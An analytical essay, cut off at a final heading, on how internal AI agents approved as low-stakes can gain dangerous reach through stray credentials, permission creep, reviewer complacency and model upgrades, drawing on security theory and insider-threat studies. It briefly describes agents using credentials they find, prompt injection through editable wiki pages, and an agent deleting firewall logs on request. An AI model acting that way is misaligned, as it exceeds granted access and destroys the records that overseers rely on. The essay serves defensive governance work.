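# Can internal AI agents classed as low-stakes become high-stakes through access and drift?

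## What it means to call an internal AI agent low-stakes

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by running commands, calling online services or editing files. Many organisations now run agents for their own staff. Before an agent goes live, they have to decide how much review and supervision it needs, and the easiest way is to look at its job. An agent that approves payments gets a longer review than one that answers questions about the holiday policy. Whether this is safe depends on what "low-stakes" means and how reliably an agent's job shows that it is low-stakes.

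### An ordinary agent and its keys

An assistant that answers staff questions, such as how to claim travel expenses, is barely an agent if it can only search the internal wiki, perhaps more than once, and write an answer with links. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, excludes systems that only retrieve and summarise text from its scope. The assistant becomes an agent in the full sense when it can also file a ticket about an outdated page or correct the page itself. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, similarly counts a system as an agent if it has tools with which it can act, for instance by running code or messaging other agents.

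The assistant needs a credential to reach the wiki. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system that the sender may make a request, and its scope is the actions it permits and the resources it covers. One token might let the assistant only read the human-resources pages, while another might let it read and edit every page in the company, including the instructions that engineers follow when they release software. An employee asking about travel expenses would not notice which token the assistant had.

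The standard rule for setting scope is least privilege, which means a user or program should have only the permissions its task needs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, gives two examples of organisations breaking this rule. In one, a calendar bot can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. In the other, an email assistant can write to any inbox. The agencies say an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce.

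Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to older software. A payroll program runs the same steps every month, so an administrator can list the permissions those steps require. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies adopting agents, recommends using an agent when people can describe the goal and the constraints but not the steps. Agents are useful in these cases because they work out the steps themselves, but this also makes the permissions they need hard to list in advance. Booth and colleagues leave open the question of how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

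An agent can get its access in three ways. The first is through its own account, with keys that no other agent or person shares, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend. The agent then has the same access no matter who is asking. If that access is broad, a junior employee can use the agent to get something their own login wouldn't allow, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem.

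Alternatively, the agent can act with the permissions of the employee who runs it. The agent then has the same access as the person asking, but that access changes from one user to the next. The same documentation assistant that can open the staff handbook for a new hire can open the payroll for the finance director.

In the remaining case, the assistant gains access without anyone deciding to grant it. Suppose an engineer once pasted a database key into a setup guide on the wiki. The assistant can read the key along with the rest of the guide, and if it has a tool for running commands, it can use the key. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the safety controls on the company's coding agent, lists among the dangers an agent that "uses a credential it happened to find" while trying to finish the job.

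An agent's effective access is therefore wider than the permissions on its account. It includes the credentials the agent can find and the people and systems that act on its output. If engineers follow the assistant's release instructions without checking them, the assistant can affect the release even without a key to the servers.

### Two senses of internal deployment

"Internal deployment" has two meanings in the literature. The broad meaning covers any use of an AI system by an organisation's own staff or systems, whether the organisation built or bought the AI. A bank's documentation assistant is an example.

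The narrow sense concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and covers only highly advanced models. A developer may use these models for its own research before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. The paper's worst cases are a model that covertly pursues its own goals while automating AI research and a company that gathers great power out of public view, both much more serious than a bank's worst cases.

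Stix and colleagues deliberately exclude ordinary workplace tools from their study. They argue that small, specialised or off-the-shelf systems are in most cases less likely to pose severe risks, because their capabilities are limited and their uses narrow. That was a fair way to limit the study, but the point about capabilities is now less convincing. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had agents in production or in pilots, and 17 of them were running closed-source models. Ten named Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's models, the state of the art at the time. An off-the-shelf agent may now run on a frontier model, so if anything keeps it harmless, it is the limits on what it can access.

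### Approval by job description

Approval by nominal use case is based on the job an agent is registered to do. In outline, the team that wants the agent describes its purpose, users and workflow. A reviewer compares this description with the organisation's categories and assigns a risk tier, such as low, medium or high, which determines how much testing, sign-off and monitoring the agent gets. The World Economic Forum playbook has a thorough version of this process. Its authorisation record covers the agent's role, mission and boundaries, then its workflow, systems and data, and finally sorts its actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. The risk tier determines what evidence the team must produce before release.

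The playbook recommends reviewing an agent's technical design as well as its job before assigning a tier, because the same agent can carry very different risks depending on whether it can send messages outside the company, change records, export data or trigger payments. Singapore's government framework also considers access and reversibility alongside the use case, according to Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI*.

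A busier organisation may classify an agent by its role alone. Its form for the documentation assistant might read "answers staff questions from internal documentation; internal users only". This description would be accurate, and the organisation would put the assistant in the low tier, but the form has no field for the scope of the assistant's access token.

### Worst harm, likely harm and average harm

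An agent's stakes are the worst harm it could plausibly cause before anyone could stop or reverse it. Stakes differ from the likelihood of harm and from the average harm per action, though people often call all three "risk".

A low-stakes agent and a high-stakes agent can cause the same average harm per action. Suppose one agent makes 100,000 small mistakes, each costing $10 of somebody's time, and another takes 100,000 actions, of which 99,999 cost nothing and one costs $1 million. The average harm is $10 per action in both cases. An organisation can tolerate the first agent indefinitely and fix it gradually, but the second may do $1 million of damage in a single action, before the organisation has seen enough actions to estimate the average.

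Risk also depends on how likely harm is. A company with few reviewers might reasonably give light supervision to an agent that could do great damage but almost certainly won't. It would be wrong to call that agent "low-stakes", because the company has judged only that the damage is unlikely. Judging how severe the damage would be takes different evidence. A year without an accident is some evidence that accidents are unlikely, but very little evidence of how bad one would be. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners accordingly want organisations to classify an agent's actions separately by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

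### Christiano's low-stakes setting

The most exact definition of "low-stakes" comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the researcher Paul Christiano sought a part of that problem small enough to work on by itself. He calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Only the system's average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than people need to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts to behave badly, people notice and retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

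The formal version has two quantities in it. Let ρ (rho) be the most that any single decision can cost, supposing that the AI behaves perfectly from then on. It therefore counts only damage that later good behaviour cannot repair. Let k be the delay before a lesson takes effect, measured in decisions: what happens at step t can shape the system's behaviour only from step t + k. Over T decisions, the goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a well-aligned system, to the order of

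ρ × k × √T.

The square root of T grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks as the system keeps working and learning. It is on the order of a hundredth of ρk after 10,000 decisions and a thousandth of ρk after a million. Christiano could derive the bound only for a mathematically convenient class of learning problems, and argues less formally that something like it should hold for neural networks. Outside machine learning, the part that matters is the product ρk, the damage an AI can do before correction arrives. If ρk is not small compared with everything at stake, the bound is not reassuring, because the loss has already happened by the time the learning helps.

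Christiano's two conditions carry over to internal company agents, though they were not written with company tools such as wikis and access tokens in mind: no single action can do much harm, and people have time to correct the agent before the harms add up. In a company, "correction" usually means that somebody notices a problem and revokes a key or restores a backup, rather than retraining a model. Both conditions describe the agent's situation rather than its job.

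Greater access can break the first condition. Suppose a wrong answer from the documentation assistant costs at most $20 of staff time, and somebody catches a recurring error within 200 answers. Then ρk, the ceiling on the loss, is $4,000. If the assistant then gets a token that can edit the release instructions, and one bad edit could cost $50,000, the ceiling for the same 200 actions rises to $10 million, which is no longer low. The real loss would almost certainly be far smaller, because reaching the ceiling would take 200 disastrous edits in a row.

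Drift threatens the second condition. Drift is gradual change, after approval, in an agent's permissions, use, oversight or underlying model. If the person who checks the assistant's answers switches from weekly to quarterly checks, k grows thirteenfold and the original $4,000 becomes $52,000, even without new access. Both changes together raise the ceiling to $130 million.

The pairing is not strict, because drift in permissions also raises the harm per action, and some kinds of access slow down correction. In one of the Australian Cyber Security Centre scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has write access to the whole file system, and a malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both, deleting records that investigators would have needed.

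Christiano also warns that even when every decision is small, matters can deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces" if people cannot understand what the AI is doing. Having time to correct an agent therefore helps a company only if someone can tell that it needs correcting.

### Four kinds of drift

Permissions drift when people add access and do not remove it. For example, an administrator might give the documentation assistant editing rights for a one-off clean-up of old pages and leave them in place afterwards. Security staff call this permission creep. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a related failure, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction" and reviews those permissions only at deployment. That review can become outdated even if nobody adds permissions, because the systems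 they give access to keep changing.

An agent's use can drift without any change to its software. For example, the customer-support team might discover that the documentation assistant is good at explaining refund rules and start pasting its answers into replies to customers. Later, someone might connect it to the script that sets up accounts for new employees. An error that used to waste ten minutes of a colleague's time would then reach people who have no reason to doubt it. The World Economic Forum expects some agents to begin as an employee's own experiment and spread between teams because they are useful. It recommends a formal review once such an agent touches company systems, works across teams or takes actions with serious consequences, but this depends on someone noticing when the agent reaches that point.

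Oversight drifts when the people who supervise an agent pay less attention to it. Anthropic's engineers report that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of its permission requests and gradually stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Some of the apparent neglect is therefore a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Whether watching is enough depends on how quickly a bad step becomes irreversible.

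An assistant drifts when a vendor or an engineering team replaces its underlying model. It keeps its name, token and place in the register, but the tests that justified its approval were run on the previous model. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can break an agent's workflow, and that some teams keep old models running for this reason. A more capable model may also be able to do things that its predecessor could not do with the same permissions. The World Economic Forum playbook calls for fresh approval if a change of model affects what the agent is in practice authorised to do, so somebody has to judge whether it does.

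### The question and the best reason to doubt it

Can an agent placed in the low tier because of its job still do great damage before anyone stops it? This could be possible from the first day, through access the job description leaves out, or later, through drift. If it is possible, does it happen often enough, or badly enough, that organisations should assign tiers by access rather than by job?

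The best reason to doubt that low-stakes internal agents become high-stakes is that most seem to do routine work that people can check and undo. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that 52% of deployed agents mainly served an organisation's own employees. The teams they interviewed had often chosen to deploy agents internally first, because mistakes there do less harm and people can supervise more easily. In 68% of deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. This evidence suggests that keeping an agent internal is itself a safety measure, and that the people who call these agents low-stakes have thought about the label.

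Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models, and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

Both sets of figures have limits. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems, recruited partly through their professional networks, and their data end in November 2025. They do not present their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Anthropic used its own model to classify actions one at a time, without information about the surrounding systems, and it cautions that reassuring averages can hide extreme cases. At a rate of 0.8%, a million actions would include 8,000 that cannot be undone, although Anthropic's example of such an action is an email to a customer, which is rarely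 disastrous.

Still, given these figures, the burden of proof should fall on those who doubt the low-stakes label, and they need more evidence than a hypothetical documentation assistant with a dangerous token. If nearly all the agents in the low tier hold narrow permissions that someone can quickly revoke, the label is accurate, and a tier system based on access would mostly add paperwork.

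## What theory says about reachable access and gradual change

Since at least the 1970s, computer scientists have studied how a program with modest permissions can end up with much greater ones. Safety researchers have studied how organisations relax their precautions over time. Together, this research explains how an agent could be higher-stakes than its job suggests, either from the first day or after some years of use.

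### The access matrix

An access matrix is a table of permissions. It has a row for each subject (a person or program that can act) and a column for each object, such as a file or database. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as the right to read it or write to it.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, turned this table into a mathematical model by adding rules, called commands, for how it can change. A command checks whether particular cells contain particular rights and, if they do, performs one or more simple operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object.

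In one of their examples, a process named Sam runs a command that creates a file called Data and makes Sam its owner. Another command lets owners share their files, and Sam uses it to give a process named Joe the right to read Data. Joe's row was empty at the start and now has an entry, although no administrator edited the table. File sharing in a company works much the same way.

The model does not fix the order of the commands because, as Harrison and colleagues write, "accesses and changes in privileges occur in an unpredictable order" in real systems. It therefore suits AI agents, whose steps nobody can list in advance.

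### From the wiki to the production database

Suppose a company keeps some of its documentation in its code repository, so an administrator lets the documentation assistant read the repository. The assistant can also run commands to test the code samples it gives to staff. Years ago, an engineer saved a key in one of the repository's files, and the key still opens the production database, which customers depend on.

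Two rules describe what can happen next. Anyone who can read the repository can get the key, and anyone who has the key and can run commands can read and change the production database. The assistant's row in the access matrix then develops like this:

| Stage | Wiki | Code repository | Key | Production database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | read | read | none | none |
| After it reads the file with the key | read | read | holds | none |
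| After it uses the key | read | read | holds | read, write |

At approval, the worst the assistant seems able to do is reveal some code or give a wrong answer, which cost $20 of staff time in the earlier example. Having the key does no damage in itself, but with the database open, one command could delete the customers' records. If that would cost $2 million, then ρ, Christiano's measure of the most a single decision can cost, is $2 million rather than $20.

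The stakes are this high from the day of approval, even before the assistant opens the file, because nothing prevents it from going through all three stages in an afternoon. Its job is the same in every row of the table. A reviewer who checks its account's permissions will see only what is in the top row, which is accurate but leaves out the database.

Tracing the chain also shows where the company could break it. It could cancel the key, replace it with a read-only one, or run the assistant's commands on a machine that cannot connect to production. Any of these would lower the stakes again, as long as there is no other route to production. Cancelling the key is probably best, since it also protects the database from everyone else who can read the repository.

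Some chains go through other people or programs. Harrison and colleagues model this with an "indirect" right, which lets one subject read a file through another subject that has access to it. Their command enters the right to read and immediately deletes it, so the table is the same before and after, although the information could have moved in between. The release instructions that engineers follow are a similar route. Comparing the account's permissions at the start and end of the month would reveal neither route.

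This reasoning would make almost everyone high-stakes, including a summer intern who can read the repository and so could find the key. At worst, the intern could do as much damage with it as the assistant could. Companies hire interns anyway because that damage is unlikely, since interns rarely go looking for keys and would be in trouble if they used one. A list of everything an agent can reach is therefore not enough to decide how much supervision it needs. The company also needs some idea of how likely the agent is to use each kind of access.

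### Whether anyone can compute what is reachable

In this example, a reviewer can easily compute what the assistant can reach by starting with the top row and applying both rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. The row has four cells and there are three possible rights, so at most 12 entries can appear and the process must end. A company with thousands of accounts would need software, but the same method works as long as the rules only add rights and nobody creates new accounts or files along the way.

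Harrison and colleagues asked whether some method works for every set of rules. They say a command "leaks" a right if it adds the right to a cell that lacked it. A starting table is unsafe for a right if any sequence of commands can leak it. Leaks are not always bad, since Sam leaks a right by sharing a file with Joe. To get a useful answer, the analyst removes trusted subjects, such as an administrator who could grant anything to anyone, before checking whether the right can still spread.

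They proved that the general question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every set of rules and every starting table. Their proof uses Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, and shows how to build a permission system that imitates any of them. Each square of the tape becomes a subject that owns the next one, and the symbols become rights. One particular right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore always predict whether a Turing machine will reach its final state, which is known to be impossible.

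The theorem rules out a universal method, but an analyst can still prove that a particular system is safe, and some restricted kinds of system have a general method. Harrison and colleagues found one for systems in which every command performs a single operation. They acknowledge that such systems are "not terribly realistic", because even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the 1976 analysis of how hard this case is to compute.

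The question is also decidable if no command can create new subjects or objects, although the computation may take impractically long. A more useful result came in the same year, when Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a specific permission system whose safety can be checked in time proportional to its size, according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook.

A company can therefore make its agents' reach easier to compute by keeping the rules simple. It should be especially careful about agents that can start other agents, open accounts for them and issue them keys, because these agents add to the table as they work. Any real company has a limited number of accounts, so the question is decidable in principle, but Harrison and colleagues point out that this does not make it easy to answer.

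Missing information is probably a bigger problem for most companies than undecidability. The theorem assumes that the analyst has the complete table and all the rules. No algorithm can flag a key in a company's repository if the key is missing from the table.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

An access matrix records what a program may do, but not whom it is acting for. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes how this led to the loss of billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Hardy calls the account "nearly true", with inessential details changed.

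Tymshare's customers could use a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. They could also name a file where the compiler would write debugging information. The compiler also kept statistics on which features of the programming language people used. It stored these in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

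The billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned its name and told the compiler to write the debugging information to it. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy could find no mistake in the code that wrote the file. It was correct when the programmers wrote it, and it "became wrong" when Tymshare added the permission. The problem was also hard to fix. The compiler could not refuse to write outside the customer's directory, because customers sometimes had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have checked for the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files too, so someone would have had to keep a list of them and update it whenever a new one appeared. The last time Hardy wrote out the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

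Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, with no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy favours using a capability, a kind of key that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, so the trick would fail.

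The documentation assistant is in the compiler's position if it has its own account and takes requests from all staff. Its position is arguably worse, because what it reads can also influence it. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. If 400 employees can edit the wiki, all 400 have a possible route to everything the assistant can reach, including the production database.

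Capabilities would help here, but less than they helped with the compiler. If the assistant receives only a key to the page in question, tricking it achieves little. But if its task requires several keys at once, the assistant, unlike the compiler, has to choose which to use, and a misleading document can influence that choice.

### How permissions add up

One added permission was enough at Tymshare, but an agent that stays in use for years may gain many more. A simple model shows how the total depends on the rates at which people add and remove permissions.

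Suppose that every quarter people remove a share r of an agent's permissions and add g new ones. If P is the number of permissions in one quarter, the number in the next is

(1 − r) × P + g.

The total stops changing when removals equal additions, which happens when r × P = g. It therefore tends towards g/r. Starting from P₀, the number after t quarters is

g/r + (P₀ − g/r) × (1 − r)^t.

The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration. Both agents start with 10 permissions and gain 6 per quarter. They differ only in how many existing permissions people remove.

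| | 5% removed per quarter | 50% removed per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 |
| After one year | about 30 | about 12 |
| After two years | about 47 | about 12 |
| In the limit | 120 | 12 |

The first agent has nearly five times its original permissions after two years and is still far from its limit. The second hardly changes. Reviewing requests more strictly would help too. If the company approved only 3 new permissions per quarter, the first agent's limit would be 60. The company could also make every permission expire after two quarters. With 6 added per quarter and no renewals, the agent would settle at no more than 12 permissions, and nobody would have to remember to remove them.

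In practice, r is likely to be low unless someone works to raise it. When an agent fails at its task because it lacks a permission, the person waiting for the result complains, but an agent with a permission it no longer needs still works. Removing the permission takes time and might break something, so the administrator has little reason to do it.

Permissions can also be more dangerous in combination. An agent that can read salaries and send email outside the company could leak the payroll. It would be a limited threat to privacy if it could not send the email or had nothing confidential to send. The number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of permissions. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n permissions, so 10 permissions make 45 pairs and 47 make 1,081. If one pair in 500 were dangerous, the agent would probably have none at the start and about two after two years.

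The model treats all permissions as equally risky, but forty-seven permissions to read public web pages are safer than one key to the production database. It also keeps g constant, although a useful agent might attract more requests as it becomes popular, or fewer once it is connected to everything people want. Counting permissions therefore cannot replace analyzing what they give access to. A rising count is a reason to repeat that analysis, since each new permission may complete a chain of access that was harmless at the last review.

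### Why organisations let it happen

The accumulation model does not explain why sensible people would let permissions build up, but Rasmussen (1997) offers an explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society*. An organisation has to stay profitable, keep its staff's workload manageable and operate safely. Managers look for ways to save money and staff look for ways to save effort, so both keep trying small changes to how they work and retain the ones that help. Over time, these changes push the organisation towards the boundary of safe operation.

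The pressures are unequal because people notice money and workload every day but may discover the safety boundary only by crossing it. An administrator who gives an agent access to a whole database rather than three tables saves an hour today and avoids several requests next month. The extra risk is invisible and has no consequences on most days.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation of these pressures that reproduced the drift towards the boundary in a variety of scenarios. This is evidence that Rasmussen's account is coherent, but only weak evidence that real organisations behave this way, because the simulation was built from his own assumptions. Organisations can also resist these pressures, for example with audits or expiry dates, and the theory alone cannot predict whether that will be enough to prevent drift.

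In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven, because an O-ring, a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets, failed. After years of work on the records, Vaughan rejected the usual explanation that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule had knowingly overruled their engineers.

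Engineers had seen damaged O-rings after earlier shuttle flights. They investigated and made repairs, such as adding heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept coming back. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. An essay published by the University of Chicago Press stresses that it became routine, with people going through the same steps each time damage appeared and again "redefining" it as acceptable. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned about the cold weather but did not have enough data to convince the managers.

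Part of the trouble was that NASA judged each new instance of damage against what it had already accepted, so its standard could move a long way in small steps. The same could happen to a company that reviews its agents every quarter. In the illustrative model with 5% removals, the agent goes from about 43 permissions to 47 in the last quarter of the second year. That 9% rise would seem unremarkable to a reviewer who compares it with the previous quarter, but the total is now nearly five times what was originally approved.

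Challenger is a persuasive example partly because we know how it ended. Organisations relax rules frequently, often because experience has shown that the rules were stricter than necessary, and few people write about the cases in which nothing went wrong. Vaughan's study therefore shows that competent people can drift into disaster while following their own procedures, but it cannot show what share of relaxed rules led to disaster.

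When people's oversight of an automated system drifts, psychologists call it complacency. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested it in 1993 with volunteers in a simple flight simulation. The volunteers steered and managed fuel while an automated system watched for faults, and they had to notice when it missed one. They did much worse at this when the automation was consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. When watching for faults was their only task, they did well in both cases. The volunteers were not pilots and the experiment was short, but a manager who approves an agent's actions between meetings is also overseeing an automated system while doing other work.

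Some of this inattention is reasonable. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and each takes a minute to check, a reviewer spends nearly 17 hours to catch one harmful action. Few people could stay alert for that long, which fits with experienced users of coding agents approving individual steps less often.

A reviewer's complacency can cancel out the benefit of a better agent. As an invented example, suppose an agent takes 10 harmful actions a month and its reviewer catches 90% of them, so one gets through. The company then installs an improved version that takes only 2, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches just 20%. On average, 1.6 harmful actions now get through each month. An agent's error rate is therefore not enough to judge whether its supervision works.

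### A more capable model with the same permissions

An agent can become more dangerous even if its permissions and supervision stay the same. The access matrix shows which routes are open to an agent, but not whether it can complete them. If a route to the production database has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the route in about 11% of attempts. One that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it in about 90%. If a vendor replaces the first model with the second, the agent will go from usually failing to usually succeeding.

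Models are improving quickly enough for this to matter between one annual review and the next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The latest figures are in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the summary in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year.

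A single replacement can also be a large step. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and the estimated time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12.

The exact figures are uncertain. Cotra notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks. According to Faisal, most of the human completion times in the November update are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

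Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

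A more basic criticism is that test tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. According to Faisal's summary, the internal horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

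This disagreement matters a lot for forecasts about AI doing whole research projects, but less for the documentation assistant. Finding a key in a file and trying it on a database might take an engineer ten minutes, and a model could manage that on either set of figures. The longer estimates matter for more complicated routes, such as one through a dozen systems with different defences.

The same METR update found that models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Getting into a database is easy to verify, since the key either works or doesn't, but deciding whether to use a key found in someone else's file takes judgment. If the pattern carries over, an agent's ability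 to gain access could improve faster than its sense of when to stop. This is only a conjecture, because designing evaluations takes a very different kind of judgment from respecting permissions.

A better model may also make fewer mistakes, recognise a prompt injection that would have fooled the old one, or ask before using a key that nobody gave it. Replacing the model could therefore make harm less likely while making the worst possible harm greater. A company that tracks only the agent's error rate would see an improvement and might supervise the agent less.

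### Possible harm and common harm

These arguments show that a low-tier agent can have a route to a production database, that its permissions can multiply, that its supervisors can stop paying attention, and that a new model can make an old route usable. They don't show how often any of this happens. To estimate risk from the access matrix, a company would need to know how many of its agents can reach a working key and how often an agent that can reach one uses it. The accumulation model needs real values for g and r, because raising the share of permissions removed each quarter from 5% to 50% reduces a serious problem to almost none.

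The theory therefore does not rule out the sceptic's case described earlier. Most internal agents may have few permissions, no stray keys within reach and owners who remove access that is no longer needed. Whether they do is an empirical question, and organisations have much longer experience of the same problem with employees, who also collect permissions as they change roles and sometimes misuse them.

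## What research on human insiders shows

Security researchers define an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's systems. Employers have long had to decide which insiders to watch most closely, and they can base this on a person's job or on what that person can access. The best-known evidence comes from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Together they studied insiders who had stolen from their employers or damaged their employers' systems.

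### Fraud by clerks and sabotage by administrators

Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues (2004), in *Insider Threat Study*, examined 23 incidents, 15 of them frauds, in banks, credit unions and other financial firms between 1996 and 2002. They used court records, investigators' files and interviews to trace each incident back from the damage to the moment the insider first had the idea.

Few of the 26 insiders were computer experts. Only 23% had technical jobs, while 31% worked in service roles and another 23% were administrative or clerical staff. In 87% of the incidents, they used simple commands that any legitimate user could give. Two credit union employees whose job included updating credit reports took money to remove bad marks from people's reports and add good ones, a fraud that cost more than $215,000. Randazzo and colleagues concluded that "neither privileged access nor technical position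 were necessary conditions" for an insider attack. Their figure of 23% for technical staff equals six people, and the text elsewhere mentions only four, but most of the insiders were non-technical on either count.

A year later, *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), a study of sabotage by the same team, found nearly the opposite. It covered 49 incidents in which the insider mainly wanted to harm the organisation or a particular person. Of these insiders, 86% had technical jobs. When they were hired, 57% received system administrator access, which lets a user change almost anything on a system, and another 33% received some other privileged access.

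| | Banking and finance | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 23 | 49 |
| Insiders in technical jobs | 23% | 86% |
| Insiders with administrator access | 17% | 57% (when hired) |
| Incidents that took only simple methods | 87% | 61% |
| Authorised access at the time of the incident | 78% | 43% |

In these cases, a person's job was a better guide to the kind of harm they did than to whether they could do harm. Clerks changed records for money, while administrators wrecked systems. Some of this contrast comes from how the cases were selected, because the sabotage study left out incidents that were mainly about money or theft. The samples also overlap, since both reports describe the same administrator, who shut down a former employer's system for three days.

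The sabotage study cannot separate an insider's job from their access, because technical staff usually get powerful access as part of the job. The banking study is more useful here because most of its insiders lacked administrator rights but could still reach something valuable. An IT department probably would not consider the right to edit a credit report "privileged", but people were willing to pay for its misuse. The pattern is less consistent in a larger set of 116 cases. Carnegie Mellon University (2006) described the typical fraudster in slides about those cases as a non-technical employee who used their own password and only legitimate commands, but added that many had privileged access.

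This is good evidence against judging insiders by seniority or job title. It is weaker evidence against judging them by a careful description of what they do, because such a description would have shown that the credit union employees could alter credit reports. The same is true of a case in the seventh edition of CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, by Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021). A clerk at a department of motor vehicles and three accomplices sold more than 1,000 fraudulent driving licences over five years, for $800 to $1,600 each. Least privilege would not have stopped the clerk, who had to be able to issue licences. Requiring a second person's approval might have, although an accomplice also worked in the office.

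Insiders with powerful access usually caused small losses, but some caused very large ones. Among the organisations in the sabotage study, 19% reported no financial loss and another 42% lost at most $20,000. About 11% lost more than $1 million, and the largest loss was "tens of millions of dollars". A company that judged the risk by the typical loss would therefore badly underestimate the damage an administrator could do.

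### What a sample of offenders leaves out

Both studies cover only insiders who did harm, so neither can show which employees are most likely to do it. To work that out, researchers would also need to know how many employees with the same jobs and access did nothing wrong.

The banking study found that 23% of the insiders had technical jobs, but it does not report the jobs of the whole workforce, so we cannot tell whether technical staff were more likely to offend than their colleagues. If 10% of all staff at those firms were technical, they were about 2.7 times as likely as their colleagues to appear among the offenders. If 40% were technical, they were less than half as likely. Similarly, the finding that nine in ten saboteurs began with privileged access comes without a figure for how many of all staff had such access.

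The samples also leave out harm that nobody discovered or reported. Keeney and colleagues found their cases through news reports, court databases and Secret Service investigations, and acknowledge that employers often keep such incidents quiet. CERT's collection has since grown to more than 3,000 incidents, but Gardner and colleagues describe it as covering people convicted or found liable in court. Adding more cases of this kind makes the figures more precise but doesn't make the sample more representative.

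The studies are still useful for showing how insiders did their damage. If a quarter of saboteurs got in through accounts nobody had closed, then employers sometimes fail to close accounts and people sometimes exploit this, regardless of how many former employees left without doing harm.

### Two traders and the controls they knew

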